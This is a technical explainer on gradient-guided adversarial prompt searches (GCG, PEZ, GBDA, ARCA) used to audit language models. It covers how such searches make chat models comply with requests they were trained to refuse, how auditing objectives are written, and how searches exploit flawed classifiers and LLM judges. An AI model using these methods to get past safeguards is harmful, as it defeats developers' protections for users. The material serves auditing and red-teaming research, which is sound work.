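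GCG draws candidates at random from the shortlists instead of following the gradient's ranking within them. Cardoso and colleagues found that a token's place within the shortlist is a poor guide to whether it will help, so a strict order would gain less than one might expect. Random draws also help when no candidate improves the prompt, because GCG tests a new set at the next step, whereas a program that always tests the top 512 would repeat the same tests.

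GCG changes one token per step because it estimates each swap's effect with the other tokens fixed. A step can include more changes if the program tests them one after another. GASLITE, an optimiser that Ben-Tov and Sharif developed for attacking search engines, makes seven swaps per step and runs the model on 256 candidates for each swap.

All of these searches also have to handle a mismatch between tokens and text. The search edits a list of tokens, but a user types text, which the tokenizer then splits into tokens. If the search puts "t" after "car", the text is "cart", which the model may read as one token that the search never tested. Wallace and colleagues converted the trigger to text and back after each replacement, and found that this rarely disrupted a search for triggers of three to six tokens. GCG discards candidates whose tokens change when converted to text and back. This check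 matters to an auditor because users can't cause a failure by typing if it occurs only for a token list that no text produces.

GCG and its variants have repeatedly made chat models comply with requests that their developers had trained them to refuse.

### Keeping several prompts at once

GCG keeps one prompt, which can reach a point where no single swap improves it, even though a better prompt is two or three swaps away. A search can reduce this risk by keeping several unfinished prompts or by restarting from different ones.

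Wallace and colleagues found that keeping several triggers made little or no difference for classifiers but considerably improved the results for question-answering models. They also got similar final losses from several random starts, which suggests that many different triggers worked about equally well.

Cardoso and colleagues got less consistent results when they searched for prompts that strongly activate one latent in Gemma 2 2B. Such a latent may respond to a single word, so a search can easily miss it. They ran GCG several times from the same starting prompt, varying only the random choice of swaps. The median gap between the best and worst runs was 20% of the strongest activation known from ordinary text. Starting from model-written text beat starting from random tokens in 62% of cases. A single unsuccessful run is therefore weak evidence that no good prompt exists.

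Cardoso and colleagues also compared four methods on 486 latents. EPO, which keeps several prompts and lets them all compete, lost to GCG on 63% of the latents. They attribute this to EPO soon filling up with small variations of one prompt, whereas their version of GCG improved six prompts independently. Their method, ADAPT, starts by building prompts from the model's next-word predictions, sorts them into groups and lets prompts compete mainly within their group. It then mixes gradient-guided swaps with swaps based on the model's predictions. ADAPT beat GCG on 70% of the latents. The two methods differ in too many ways for the result to show which part of ADAPT helped most, but EPO's poor performance suggests that keeping extra prompts helps only if they stay different from one another.

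### Searching between the tokens

All the methods so far swap one token for another. GBDA and PEZ instead move the prompt gradually through the space between tokens and turn it back into tokens during the search or at the end.

GBDA, which Chuan Guo and colleagues introduced in 2021 to mislead text classifiers, gives each token j at each position i a score θᵢⱼ. It adds random noise nᵢⱼ to the scores and turns them into the weights of a blend:

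wᵢⱼ = exp((θᵢⱼ + nᵢⱼ)/T) / Σₖ exp((θᵢₖ + nᵢₖ)/T)

A low temperature T puts nearly all the weight on one token, while a high T spreads it over many. The model takes the blend of embeddings as input, and the program uses the gradient to adjust the scores. At the end, it draws real prompts according to the scores, 100 of them in Ben-Tov and Sharif's set-up, and keeps the one with the lowest loss.

A blend can have a lower loss than any real prompt. In the toy case where the swap from a to b doubled the loss, the loss first fell to about 0.22 at a blend of the two. GBDA could settle near such a blend and then draw only prompts that are much worse.

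PEZ, which Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, introduced, takes every gradient at real tokens. It keeps a continuous prompt P, which is a list of embeddings that needn't match any tokens. Each step does three things:

1. Find P′, the real tokens whose embeddings are nearest to P.
2. Calculate the gradient g of the loss at P′.
3. Move P by −γg, where γ is the step size.

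At the end, the program replaces P with the nearest real tokens.

PEZ keeps P so that small movements can add up. In the toy case, the search starts at a = (1, 0), where the gradient is (0.5, −1). With a step size of 0.1, the first step leads to (0.95, 0.1), which is still closest to a. A program that returned to the nearest token after every step would never leave a. PEZ continues to (0.9, 0.2), (0.85, 0.3) and (0.8, 0.4). The last point is closer to d than to a, and d is the one swap that lowers the loss. PEZ has found d without running the model on any shortlist, but this depends on where the tokens lie, and the procedure doesn't guarantee that the nearest token is a good one.

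Wen and colleagues wanted to avoid the computation AutoPrompt requires, which grows quickly if the program tests every candidate at every position. Their main demonstration was finding a text prompt for a given picture. They used CLIP, a model that represents pictures and texts as vectors in the same space, and defined the loss as one minus the cosine similarity between the prompt's vector and the picture's. For a photograph of a campfire under the night sky, the prompt included "campfire" and "milkyway" among nonsense words.

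They then gave the prompts to an image generator and compared the new pictures with the originals. On one set of pictures, PEZ's eight-token prompts reached a similarity of 0.697. A specialised tool that used a captioning model and a bank of more than 100,000 phrases reached 0.707 with prompts of about 77 tokens. Longer PEZ prompts kept lowering the loss, but the new pictures were best at about 16 tokens. As with AutoPrompt's common answers, a search can keep improving its score after the results the score is meant to measure have stopped improving.

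### Fourteen optimisers with equal compute

Ben-Tov and Sharif compared 14 optimisers on the same task, using four models with 8 to 26 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 families. Each optimiser had to find 20 tokens that would make a model give a specified reply to a request it should refuse. Each optimiser had 180 runs, with three random starts for each of 15 requests on each model. A run could use up to 3 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, about as many as one run of the original GCG.

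They ranked the optimisers on each run by the lowest loss reached, from 1 for the best to 14 for the worst, and averaged the ranks. PAL came first with an average of about 3, followed by MAC with about 3.5 and GCG with about 4.5. PAL is GCG with small changes to how it draws candidates. MAC adds momentum to GCG by combining each new gradient with those of earlier steps, so that one unusual gradient has less influence. GBDA and PEZ ranked low, and HotFlip came last by a significant margin.

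ARCA was among the 14, but only as a prompt optimiser. Jones and colleagues designed it mainly to search over prompts and outputs together, which it couldn't do here because Ben-Tov and Sharif fixed the reply in advance. The comparison therefore provides little evidence of how well ARCA performs that joint search.

To decide which differences could be due to chance, Ben-Tov and Sharif used a Nemenyi test, which gives a critical difference between average ranks. For K optimisers and N runs it is

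CD = q √(K(K + 1) / 6N)

For 14 optimisers and a 5% significance level, q is about 3.35. With 180 runs, the critical difference is 1.48. PAL's lead over GCG barely exceeds this, while MAC's lead over GCG falls short of it and could be chance. The test assumes that the 180 runs are independent, but they involve only 15 requests and four models, so PAL's narrow win is less certain than the test suggests.

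The broad order seems fairly robust. It hardly changed with a third of the compute. With a thirtieth, PAL was still first and HotFlip last, although the order in between changed more. A second comparison, on models that turn texts into vectors for search, gave a very similar ranking. The optimisers that reached a lower loss also tended to produce replies closer to the specified ones. But Ben-Tov and Sharif didn't tune each optimiser for each model, and average ranks don't show whether the top optimiser's loss was slightly or far lower.

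### How much the gradient contributes

The most surprising entry is RAL, which is PAL with random numbers in place of the gradient. Its shortlists are therefore random, yet its average rank was about 5. GCG, the standard gradient-guided search, led it by about half a rank. That is well inside the critical difference, so the comparison found no clear difference between the two.

This doesn't mean that the gradient is useless, because the two optimisers also use very different numbers of candidates per step. The table counts a backward pass as two forward passes, as before, and assumes that the searches have no other large costs:

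| Optimiser | Candidates per step | Uses a gradient | Steps for the same compute | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | 128 | yes | about 2,000 | about 3 |
| MAC | 256 | yes | about 1,000 | about 3.5 |
| GCG | 512 | yes | about 500 | about 4.5 |
| RAL | 32 | no | about 8,000 | about 5 |

The gradient accounts for less than 1% of GCG's compute, so RAL saves almost no compute by leaving it out. Both optimisers test around a quarter of a million swaps per run. GCG tests better-chosen swaps but can accept only about 500, while RAL tests random ones and can accept up to 8,000, continuing from the new prompt each time. The ranking of the three gradient-guided optimisers in the table fits this explanation, since those with fewer candidates and more steps did better. That could be a coincidence, because PAL and MAC differ from GCG in other ways.

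PAL and RAL are a better comparison. They are about two ranks apart, which is more than the critical difference, so the gradient probably does help. But PAL also tests four times as many candidates per step, and a clean test would give both the same number. HotFlip, which chooses swaps by the gradient alone and never tests them, came last. It did far worse than RAL, which tests every swap and doesn't use the gradient.

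On a harder task, the gradient appears to matter much more. *Claudini* (2026) compares 33 published methods on five models, again with equal compute. Each method had to find 15 tokens that would make the model write ten tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary. GCG reached an average loss of 4.4, while the four methods classed as gradient-free averaged between 10.5 and 15.7. AI agents have since designed optimisers that beat all the published methods, mostly by recombining parts of those methods and retuning their settings.

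One plausible reason for the disagreement is that parts of a fluent reply are already fairly probable, and many different swaps make the reply slightly more probable, so random candidates often include a useful one. A random string of tokens is extremely improbable and useful swaps are rare, so a search without a gradient may use nearly all its runs on useless ones. However, RAL wasn't among the 33 methods, so the gradient-free searches may also have done badly for reasons specific to them. GCG++, an optimiser from the same paper as PAL and RAL, did worse than plain GCG on this task, with an average loss of 6.8, so the order of the gradient-guided methods also changes with the task.

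How well a search works also depends on the model. ARCA, again with a fixed output, ranked 18th of the 33 by average loss, but it was second on Gemma-2-2B, third on Gemma-7B and 27th on Qwen-2.5-7B. GBDA and PEZ both had an average loss of about 11, yet two newer methods that also search between the tokens did about as well as GCG. An auditor can't safely choose a search from a general ranking, so it's worth trying several on the model in question, with a failure that is known to exist, before relying on any.

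## Writing an objective for the failure you want to find

In most of the searches described so far, someone had decided in advance exactly what the model should output, such as a wrong label or a particular reply. An auditor often knows only what kind of reply would be bad. Jones and colleagues therefore use an auditing objective, a score φ(x, o) that is high when prompt x and output o together show the behaviour sought. If f(x) is the model's greedy completion of x, the auditor's problem is to

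maximise φ(x, o) subject to f(x) = o

The problem is hard because the condition requires the model to produce the English reply when given the French prompt. GPT-2 has about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ possible three-token outputs, and each prompt leads to only one of them. Without the condition, the problem would be trivial, since anyone can write down a French prompt and an English reply.

### Three objectives

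Jones and colleagues give objectives for three kinds of behaviour. The notation 1[…] stands for 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

| Behaviour | Objective | Hard constraints | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes a fixed output o*, such as a senator's name | 1[o = o*] | The output | None |
| A harmless prompt about a celebrity leads to a toxic output | StartsWith(x, celebrity) + NotToxic(x) + Toxic(o) | The celebrity's name at the start | Harmless prompt, toxic output |
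| A French prompt leads to an English output | French(x) + English(o) | None | Both languages |

A hard constraint is either met or not, and the program can enforce it by fixing the required tokens in place. A search for a prompt that produces "Ed Markey" therefore edits only the prompt. A score varies by degree, which helps the search because the program can detect when a swap makes the output slightly more English.

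### Replacing the greedy constraint

The condition f(x) = o has no gradient that can guide the search. In one example, a model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33 as the next word. If a small change to the prompt's embeddings lowers 0.44 to 0.43, greedy decoding still picks "all", so the output stays the same and the slope is zero. At the point where "the" overtakes "all", the output jumps, so the slope is undefined.

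Jones and colleagues therefore drop the condition and add the log-probability of the output to the objective:

maximise φ(x, o) + λ log p(o | x)

The log-probability changes smoothly, and it rises as the output's probability increases, even while another output is still more likely. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021), which introduced GBDA, had used the same method to keep altered texts close to the originals, replacing a hard limit on the difference between them with a penalty for it.

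If the weight λ is too small, the search can settle on a perfect example of the failure that the model would never produce, and if it's too large, the search drifts towards predictable text with nothing wrong in it. The new term only guides the search. ARCA still reports success only when the model's greedy completion is o and φ exceeds a threshold.

The log-probability alone guarantees that greedy decoding will produce o when p(o | x) is above 0.5. This probability is the product of the conditional probabilities of the output's tokens. Each factor is at most 1, so no factor can be smaller than the product, and every factor must be above 0.5. Since the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, every rival token at every step is below 0.5. Greedy decoding therefore picks each token of o in turn.

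Jones and colleagues state this guarantee for a probability of "at least 0.5", but it can fail at exactly 0.5, because a one-token output can then tie with a rival that also has a probability of 0.5.

Greedy decoding can produce an output even when the output's total probability is low. If three output tokens each have a conditional probability of 0.4, the whole output has a probability of only 0.064, but greedy decoding still produces it if no other token has a probability above 0.3 at any step. An output with conditional probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.45 has a higher total probability, about 0.36, but greedy decoding does not produce it if another token has a probability of 0.55 at the last step. A search that maximises log p(o | x) would rank the second output above the first, even though greedy decoding produces only the first.

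A margin avoids this problem. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) searched for prompts that make the open model Pythia-12B write a chosen token. It maximised the gap between that token's logit (the model's raw score, before conversion to a probability) and the highest logit of any other token. The gap equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities, so it is +0.29 when the chosen token has probability 0.4 and its rival 0.3, and −0.20 when they have 0.45 and 0.55. Greedy decoding picks the chosen token whenever the gap is above zero. For a longer output, the gap has to be above zero at every position, and a search that maximises the smallest gap would get information about only one position at a time.

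### How a search exploits mistakes in the score

A search maximises the score the auditor wrote, even where that score is wrong. When Jones and colleagues tried neural toxicity classifiers as part of φ, the search returned pairs that the classifiers rated as toxic but that weren't examples of the behaviour they wanted.

This is not surprising, because HotFlip and GBDA were invented to fool classifiers. Guo and colleagues cut a BERT classifier's accuracy on AG's News from 95.1% to 2.5%. When φ contains a classifier, a search can raise the score either by making the audited model misbehave or by finding text that the classifier misclassifies, and such text may well be easier to find.

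Jones and colleagues switched to scoring single tokens. They ran a toxicity classifier on each token by itself to get a probability p_tox, and defined

φ(x, o) = Σ log(1 − p_tox(xᵢ)) + Σ log p_tox(oᵢ)

where the sums run over the tokens of the prompt and of the output. The program calculates p_tox once for the whole vocabulary and then only has to look it up. An auditor can also read the highest-scoring tokens before starting the search and correct any that are obviously wrong.

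However, the score ignores word order and context. "Nobody likes you" is an unkind sentence made of harmless words, so it would get a low toxicity score. As Guo and colleagues point out, adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, but it would hardly change a sum over tokens. This objective misses any harm that comes from how words are combined, which probably includes most of what worries developers today, such as bad medical advice.

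Single-token scores also produce false alarms. The toxicity search returned "black hole" as the completion of "Did you hear that quantum predicted miniature", and "metal body" for a prompt about Elon Musk, presumably because one of the words scored as toxic by itself. The language search used a tool that gives each token a probability of belonging to each of 176 languages. The search accepted "bis albeit" as a German prompt and "DHS latitude lieu" as a French one. Many of the other French prompts use "affluent", "chef", "latitude" and "tenant", which are also English words, so it's less surprising that GPT-2 continued them in English. These prompts include "faire affluent lieu versdu", though "faire" is clearly French.

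Another weakness of the formula is that its sum rewards outputs in which every token is somewhat toxic, whereas Jones and colleagues counted an output as toxic if at least one token had a p_tox above 0.5. Two tokens at 0.3 score −2.4 but fail this test, while one token at 0.9 and one at 0.01 pass it with a lower score of −4.7. A search can therefore leave a valid example for another pair with a higher score.

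Even an exact match with the target output may not be the failure you want to find. Jones and colleagues took the target outputs for some of their fixed-output searches from online comments that at least half of the human annotators had called toxic. One of these outputs was "pig", and ARCA found that GPT-2 writes it after "guinea". This satisfies the objective, but "guinea pig" is not an insult.

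Later work often replaces φ with a language model that judges the whole reply, because such a score can take account of meaning and a token score can't. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) describes the behaviour in a written question with a target answer, and uses the log-probability that the judge gives that answer as the score. One of the questions is whether a reply supports the false claim that matadors wave red capes because the colour angers bulls.

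But a search can exploit a judge too. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic prompt optimizer raised its score by having the model begin every explanation with boilerplate that added nothing but terms the judge scored highly. The judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 directories used to tune it, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories. An auditor who uses a judge should measure its accuracy on examples that weren't used to tune it, and someone still has to read what the search returns.

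### Ruling out useless solutions

A pair can satisfy the objective and still be useless if the prompt is gibberish, is about nothing in particular, or contains the answer. Jones and colleagues added a fix for each problem.

Against gibberish, they took a perplexity term from Guo and colleagues. For a prompt of m tokens it is

φ_perp(x) = [log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₘ | x₁, …, xₘ₋₁)] / (m − 1)

The term φ_perp is the average log-probability of the prompt's tokens after the first, and the perplexity is exp(−φ_perp). If every token has a probability of 0.01, the term is −4.6 and the perplexity is 100; if every token has a probability of 0.0001, they are −9.2 and 10,000. The program multiplies the term by a weight λ_perp and adds it to the objective. Jones and colleagues tried weights of 0, 0.5 and 1 for fixed outputs, and 0, 0.3 and 0.6 for toxic completions. With a weight of 0.5, the term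 adds 2.3 more to the objective for the first prompt than for the second. If λ, the weight on the output's log-probability, is 1, making the output ten times more probable has the same effect.

An ordinary-looking prompt is more useful to an auditor because users are more likely to write something like it. *ASTPrompter* (2024) builds its whole method on this argument, borrowing from stress tests in aviation and self-driving cars that look for the likely routes to a failure. However, fluency has a price. These are some of the prompts that Thompson and colleagues found when they wanted Pythia-12B to write "dog" next:

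| Prompt | Perplexity | Logit gap |
|---|---|---|
| "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a" | 72 | −1.58 |
| "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your" | 91 | 0.97 |
| "canine not running is shown by 1. >The" | 208 | 3.24 |
| "canine reading", then fragments of code | 18,840 | 4.62 |

The most fluent prompt fails, but changing its last word from "a" to "your" makes it work. The prompt with the largest gap is nonsense. For comparison, 12-token pieces of ordinary text from Pythia's training data have a typical perplexity of about 40, and a perplexity of 121 is only one standard deviation above the mean. Thompson and colleagues found no reliable way to choose the weight in advance, so they ran eight weights between 0.1 and 10 side by side.

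It's less clear that the term makes prompts easier to understand. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) searched for prompts with the same effect as a given one, and a similar penalty led to fewer strange tokens but a worse match. Cardoso and colleagues asked three people to rate how clearly the prompts for 60 latents showed what each latent responds to. Adding a penalty with a weight of 1 to GCG didn't significantly change the ratings, and larger weights weakened the latents' responses. An auditor looking for a sentence that a user might type has more reason to use the term than someone studying latents, but should also do a run with a weight of zero, as Jones and colleagues did.

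Jones and colleagues measured fluency with the audited model itself, GPT-2. Thompson and colleagues report that using a larger model leads to more understandable prompts, though a larger model takes more compute and must divide text into the same tokens as the audited model.

Jones and colleagues fixed the first tokens of a prompt to make it about something in particular. For the fixed outputs, they used "She said", "Did you hear that", "LeBron James", "Donald Trump" or no prefix. For toxic completions, they used a celebrity's name followed by "is a" or "has a". A prefix rules out prompts about unrelated subjects and makes the results easier to interpret, since a toxic continuation of "Roger Federer is a" is plainly about Roger Federer. But the search can then find only failures whose prompts begin with the chosen words, and the auditor has to think of those words.

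A ban on overlap between the prompt and the desired output addresses copying. Language models tend to repeat words from their prompts, so including a word in the prompt is often the easiest way to make a model produce it. Thompson and colleagues rejected every prompt containing "dog" because the search otherwise often just repeated the word. Li and colleagues, who trained a language model to write the prompts, found that some versions mainly learned to write "repeat after me" followed by the desired text.

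Jones and colleagues' ban also covers near-copies. After lowercasing everything and removing spaces, it excludes a prompt token of more than three characters if the token starts with all but the last letter of an output token, or if an output token starts with it. If the output contains the token "senator", this rules out "Senators" and "sena". For shorter tokens, the program excludes only exact matches. The rule checks how words begin, so copied endings can get past it, as when "kward and" leads to "awkward". It also can't exclude synonyms. Thompson and colleagues' ban on "dog" had the same limitation, so the search could still use "canine".

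Li and colleagues retrain their prompt writer several times, penalising prompts like those from earlier rounds, rather than banning copying outright. The first round often settles on repetition, so later rounds have to find something else. This avoids having to predict every useless solution but requires training a model.

### Auditing or filtering with the same score

A developer could also use φ as a run-time filter. Jones and colleagues give four reasons to prefer an audit, some of which have held up better than others.

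They support their concern about false positives by citing Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, which tested four ways of making GPT-2 less toxic. One was a filter that generated ten replies and returned the one that a classifier rated least toxic. The study's best-known figures concern the other methods, one of which raised perplexity 2.1-fold on harmless tweets in what the study calls White-Aligned English and 4.3-fold on those mentioning minority identities. A filter leaves the model's perplexity unchanged because it acts only on finished text.

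Crowd workers compared the filter's replies with those of plain GPT-2 and judged the filtered ones to be lower in quality when the prompt was in African-American English. Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the classifier's training data, in which annotators had often mistaken the dialect for toxic language.

Current filters make fewer mistakes on average. The filter in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which Anthropic built to stop people from getting dangerous information out of Claude, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 more refusals. The increase could still be much higher for some users.

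In an audit, a false positive only wastes the auditor's time, as long as somebody reads the results. If the developer trains the model on unread results, the bias can come back. Among other methods, Xu and colleagues tested further training on text labelled as non-toxic, which also made the model worse at African-American English.

Some systems can't refuse, but they can still use a filter that chooses among several outputs. Xu and colleagues' filter always returns one of its ten replies, and a robot's controller could choose among several instructions in the same way. Generating about ten times as much text may be too slow for a moving robot, and the method fails if all the candidates are bad. The filter did poorly on toxic prompts because GPT-2 rarely continued them harmlessly.

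Speed is now the weakest of the four reasons. The filter in *Constitutional Classifiers* added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reduces this overhead by starting with a linear probe, a very simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity, and using larger classifiers only as a second stage. *Toxicity Detection for Free* needs no separate classifier and detects toxic prompts from the model's own output probabilities before it has written a reply. The single-token scores that Jones and colleagues used are a table, so looking them up at run time would take almost no time. Speed matters only for scores that take a lot of compute, such as those from a large language model judging every reply.

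Their stronger argument is that an audit can work with a score that detects only some instances of a failure. But the search optimises φ, so it can't be expected to find a kind of failure that φ never detects. With the single-token toxicity score, for example, an audit and a filter would both miss "nobody likes you".

A developer can combine measures taken before release with measures at run time, and there is some evidence that their effects add up. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) combined removing toxic documents from the training data with filtering the model's output. For non-toxic prompts, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 was 44% for the ordinary model, 17% after the strictest cleaning of the training data, 5% with the output filter, and 1% with both.

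These figures come from an automatic toxicity score. Welbl and colleagues found that after they applied strong measures to reduce toxicity, human raters often disagreed with the high scores that remained. The measures also made the model worse at writing about marginalised groups. Cleaning the training data is also different from auditing the model, so the study only indirectly supports combining an audit with a filter.

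Combining an audit with a filter is most useful when they use different scores. If both use φ, they both miss any reply that φ wrongly rates as harmless. With different scores, the auditor can search for replies that the audit's score rates as bad but the filter would let through, which are the failures users would see.

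## How ARCA searches over prompts and outputs together

ARCA edits both the prompt and the output during its search. Under greedy decoding, each prompt x has exactly one output f(x), so an auditor could instead edit only the prompt, generate f(x), and score the pair as φ(x, f(x)). For most of an ARCA run, the current output differs from what the model would generate from the current prompt. The search succeeds when the model does generate that output from that prompt and the pair scores well enough on φ.

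### Why edit an output that the prompt determines

Suppose the auditor wants a French prompt with an English reply, but GPT-2 continues the current prompt in French. Suppose also that swapping one token in the prompt raises the probability of a particular English reply from one in a million to one in a thousand. The swap helps, but greedy decoding still produces the French reply, so the output half of φ(x, f(x)) stays the same. A search over prompts alone therefore can't distinguish this swap from a useless one. If the failure is rare, nearly every helpful swap before the last one will leave the output unchanged in this way.

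In a joint search, the candidate output o already contains the English reply, and the score is φ(x, o) + λ log p(o | x). With λ = 1, a swap that makes this reply 1,000 times more likely adds log 1,000, or about 6.9. Jones and colleagues argue that the search can move o towards the target behaviour directly, whereas changing the prompt x affects the model's output f(x) only indirectly. They expect this to matter most for rare behaviours, where the search has little other information to guide it.

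The auditor could get the same signal by picking one English reply in advance and searching for a prompt that produces it, but some replies may not be the greedy completion of any prompt. A search for one of those would use up its whole budget and fail. A joint search can switch to another English reply that the model is closer to producing.

The log-probability also gives a lower bound on how often a model shows the behaviour when it samples its replies at random. The chance of the behaviour is the sum of the probabilities of all the outputs that count as the behaviour, so it is at least p(o | x) for any one of them. If one bad reply to a prompt has a probability of 0.02, the model misbehaves on that prompt at least 2% of the time.

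The talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* describes a later method that also uses a lower bound, but to train a model to find failures. When a behaviour is rare, that model gets very little reward to learn from. The method therefore samples from a separate proposal model, which provides a smoother reward that the speaker calls the propensity bound. In contrast, ARCA works with one output at a time and needs no training.

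### What the plain gradient leaves out

The obvious way to run a joint search is to treat the prompt and output as one long list of tokens and use the linear estimate at every position. This works for the prompt but not for the output. Take the output "New York", where each word is one token:

log p("New York" | x) = log p("New" | x) + log p("York" | x, "New")

"New" is the token the model predicts in the first term and part of its input in the second. The model uses a token's embedding only when the token is in its input, so the gradient at the embedding of "New" comes entirely from the second term. This gradient reflects how "New" affects the probability of "York", but not how likely "New" is after the prompt. Nothing comes after "York", so it is never an input and the gradient at its embedding is exactly zero.

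The same holds for an output of any length n. The gradient of log p(o | x) at position i covers only the predictions at positions i + 1 to n, so at position n it covers none.

AutoPrompt, which Jones and colleagues adapted for comparison, takes a single gradient of the whole objective at the current token. At the last output position, it therefore ranks the vocabulary by φ alone. In the French example, its shortlist would contain the most English-looking tokens, however unlikely the model is to write them. If φ had no relation to the model's predictions, a shortlist of 32 tokens out of 50,257 would on average hold about 0.06% of the model's probability. AutoPrompt then computes the full objective exactly for each shortlisted token, but it can only choose among those 32.

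### Splitting the score in two

ARCA avoids the problem by separating what it can calculate exactly from what it has to estimate. Write o₍ᵢ→ᵥ₎ for the output with token v at position i. The score of that choice is

s(v) = φ(x, o₍ᵢ→ᵥ₎) + λ log p(o₍ᵢ→ᵥ₎ | x)

By the chain rule, the log-probability is a sum of three parts:

- log p(o₁ … oᵢ₋₁ | x), for the tokens before v
- log p(v | x, o₁ … oᵢ₋₁), for v itself
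- log p(oᵢ₊₁ … oₙ | x, o₁ … oᵢ₋₁, v), for the tokens after v

The part for the earlier tokens is the same for every candidate. The part for v is the model's next-token prediction at that point, which one forward pass produces for the whole vocabulary. Jones and colleagues call these two parts together, multiplied by λ, the autoregressive term. Only the part for the later tokens would need a separate run for each candidate, because those predictions depend on v.

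ARCA therefore ranks the candidates by

λ log p(v | x, o₁ … oᵢ₋₁) + a linear estimate of [φ(x, o₍ᵢ→ᵥ₎) + λ log p(oᵢ₊₁ … oₙ | x, o₁ … oᵢ₋₁, v)]

Linearity also explains why the autoregressive term has no error. The predicted token's log-probability is the dot product of its one-hot vector and the model's list of log-probabilities. This product is linear in the one-hot vector, with each token's log-probability as its slope, so a linear estimate of it is exact. The plain gradient misses this slope because it includes only the token's effect as an input.

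Often φ doesn't need estimating either. If it is a sum of single-token scores, as in the toxicity and language searches, the program can look up every token's score in a table. With these scores, the ranking at the last output position is exact for the whole vocabulary, because there are no later tokens to predict. The linear estimate matters most near the start of the output, where more text follows each token.

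Prompt tokens get no autoregressive term, because log p(o | x) doesn't include the probability of the prompt. But if the auditor adds the perplexity term to make the prompt more natural, each prompt token after the first also has two roles. The plain gradient would reflect how the token affects the fluency of the words after it, but not whether it fits the words before it. The same split would fix this, with λ_perp/(m − 1) times log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) as the exact part. ARCA's printed pseudocode sets the autoregressive term to zero for all prompt tokens, so an auditor who uses the perplexity term should consider adding this part.

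### Three candidates for the last token

Suppose the prompt ends in "est", French for "is", and the program is choosing the last token of the output. The numbers are invented. φ is the logarithm of a score for how English each token looks, ignoring the other tokens' contributions, and λ is 1.

| Candidate | φ | Model's probability | Log-probability | Full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "weather" | −0.1 | 0.000001 | −13.8 | −13.9 |
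| "important" | −0.5 | 0.30 | −1.2 | −1.7 |
| "une" | −3 | 0.60 | −0.5 | −3.5 |

"Weather" ranks first by φ alone, although the model would almost never write it here. With the autoregressive term added, "important" ranks first, because it looks slightly less English but is hundreds of thousands of times more probable.

The choice depends on λ but isn't very sensitive to it in this case. "Important" scores best for any λ between about 0.03 and 3.6. Below that range "weather" scores best, and above it "une" does, which would take the search back to ordinary French.

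Greedy decoding would still produce "une", which has twice the probability of "important", so the pair is not yet a solution and the prompt has to change. The program returns to the prompt, keeps "important" in the output, and looks for swaps that make "important" more probable. If a swap raises "important" to 0.48 and lowers "une" to 0.42, the full score rises from −1.7 to −1.2, assuming that the new prompt looks just as French. Greedy decoding now produces "important". The search can stop if φ is also high enough, even though "important" is a French word too.

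When ranking candidates for the shortlist, the printed pseudocode mistakenly adds the plain probability p(v | x, o₁ … oᵢ₋₁), without the logarithm or λ. The three scores would then be −0.1, −0.2 and −2.4, and "weather" would come first again. Because a probability lies between 0 and 1, it can never outweigh a difference of more than 1 in φ, however unlikely the token is. The paper's equations and the pseudocode's exact rescoring step both include the logarithm and λ, so anyone writing their own version should follow the equations.

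### Averaging gradients at random tokens

The rest of the ranking still relies on a linear estimate, which becomes less accurate with distance from the token where the program takes the gradient. HotFlip and AutoPrompt take it at the current token. ARCA puts k random tokens, v₁ to v_k, in that position one at a time, takes the gradient at each, and averages the results.

If g₁ to g_k are the gradients at these tokens, the program ranks each candidate v by

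e_v · (g₁ + … + g_k)/k

As with a single gradient, the rest of the estimate is the same for every candidate and drops out.

The toy loss from the derivation of the swap estimate, L(e) = 0.5e₁ − e₂ + 2e₂², shows how averaging can help. The current token was a = (1, 0), and the candidates were b = (0, 1), c = (2, 0) and d = (0.5, 0.2). Under the gradient at a, b ranked first, although swapping to b doubles the loss and only d lowers it. The gradients at b, c and d are (0.5, 3), (0.5, −1) and (0.5, −0.2), which average to (0.5, 0.6). The table gives each token's dot product with several gradients. Lower is better, and only the order within a column matters.

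| Token | True loss | Gradient at a | Average at b, c and d | Average at all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| b | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| c | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| d | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.29 |

The average at b, c and d ranks d first and the current token second, as the true loss does. The loss rises steeply in the e₂ direction at b, and including that slope corrects the mistake.

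But averaging can also mislead. If the program also includes the gradient at a, the average becomes (0.5, 0.2) and b ranks first again. The loss is lowest in the middle of the e₂ direction and higher on both sides, but an average of slopes is a single slope, which can favour one side or the other but never the middle. Averaging more gradients can't fix this, so exact rescoring is still necessary.

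Jones and colleagues conjecture that averaging makes the estimate less noisy and more accurate across the whole vocabulary. The claim about accuracy is true in the simple case of a quadratic loss like this one, where the average of the gradients at several tokens equals the gradient at the average of their embeddings. Averaging over many random tokens therefore moves the starting point of the estimate to the centre of the vocabulary. The mean squared distance from a random token to the centre is half that between two random tokens. The error from curvature grows with the square of the distance, so averaging roughly halves its mean.

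With k independent draws, the error falls to (1 + 1/k)/2 of its value for a single random token. That is 0.55 for 10 draws and 0.52 for 32, so most of the benefit comes from the first few. The formula assumes a quadratic function, which a language model's log-probability is not, and even a halved error can be large compared with the differences between the best candidates. After a few rounds, the current token also has one advantage over a random one, because the search chose it for working well and useful replacements may resemble it.

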